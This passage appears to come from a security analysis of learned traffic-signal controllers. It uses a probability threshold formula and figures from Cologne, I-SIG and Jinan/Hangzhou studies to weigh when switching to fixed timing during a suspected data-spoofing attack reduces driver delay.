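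In the Cologne study, the learned signal beat fixed timing under every realizable attack tested. Even during the worst attack, switching to the fixed plan would have raised the average wait by 37%, from 28.4 to 38.9 seconds. By contrast, the 2018 attack on I-SIG left drivers worse off than if the city had never installed the system.

Let $W_0$ be the normal wait, $W_a$ the wait under attack, $W_f$ the wait under the fallback plan and $q$ the probability that an alarm is genuine. Switching reduces the expected wait if

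$$q>\frac{W_f-W_0}{W_a-W_0}$$

For Cologne, the threshold is (38.9 − 5.3) ÷ (28.4 − 5.3) = 1.45. No probability can exceed 1, so switching to the fallback plan never helps. A better fallback plan that kept the average wait to 12 seconds would lower the threshold to 0.29.

The same calculation works for I-SIG with delay in place of waiting time. If delay without I-SIG is 100, the 2018 estimates put it at 73.4 with I-SIG and 123.4 under attack, so the signal should switch only if an alarm is more than 53% likely to be genuine. With the smaller estimate of I-SIG's normal benefit, the threshold is about 29%. When attacks are rare, the chance that a single alarm is genuine may be far below either threshold. In the earlier example of a roadside detector, it was only about one in 30.

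Missing data can justify switching to fixed timing sooner. Li and colleagues report results for 15 combinations of three controllers and five datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou. Without a defence, the controllers still beat fixed timing in 10 combinations when a quarter of the sensors were lost, but did worse in all 15 when half were lost. With half lost, adding MDRC let them beat fixed timing in nine. A signal that responds to an attack by discarding reports should therefore track how much data it has left.

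An automatic fallback also gives attackers a new target. In Cologne, someone who sent obviously false reports to trigger the fixed plan would raise the average wait from 5.3 to 38.9 seconds, more than any of the realizable attacks did by misleading the policy. This tactic would be less effective if the controller discarded only the reports from the suspect approach, or if it fell back on actuated control with roadside detectors instead of a fixed plan.
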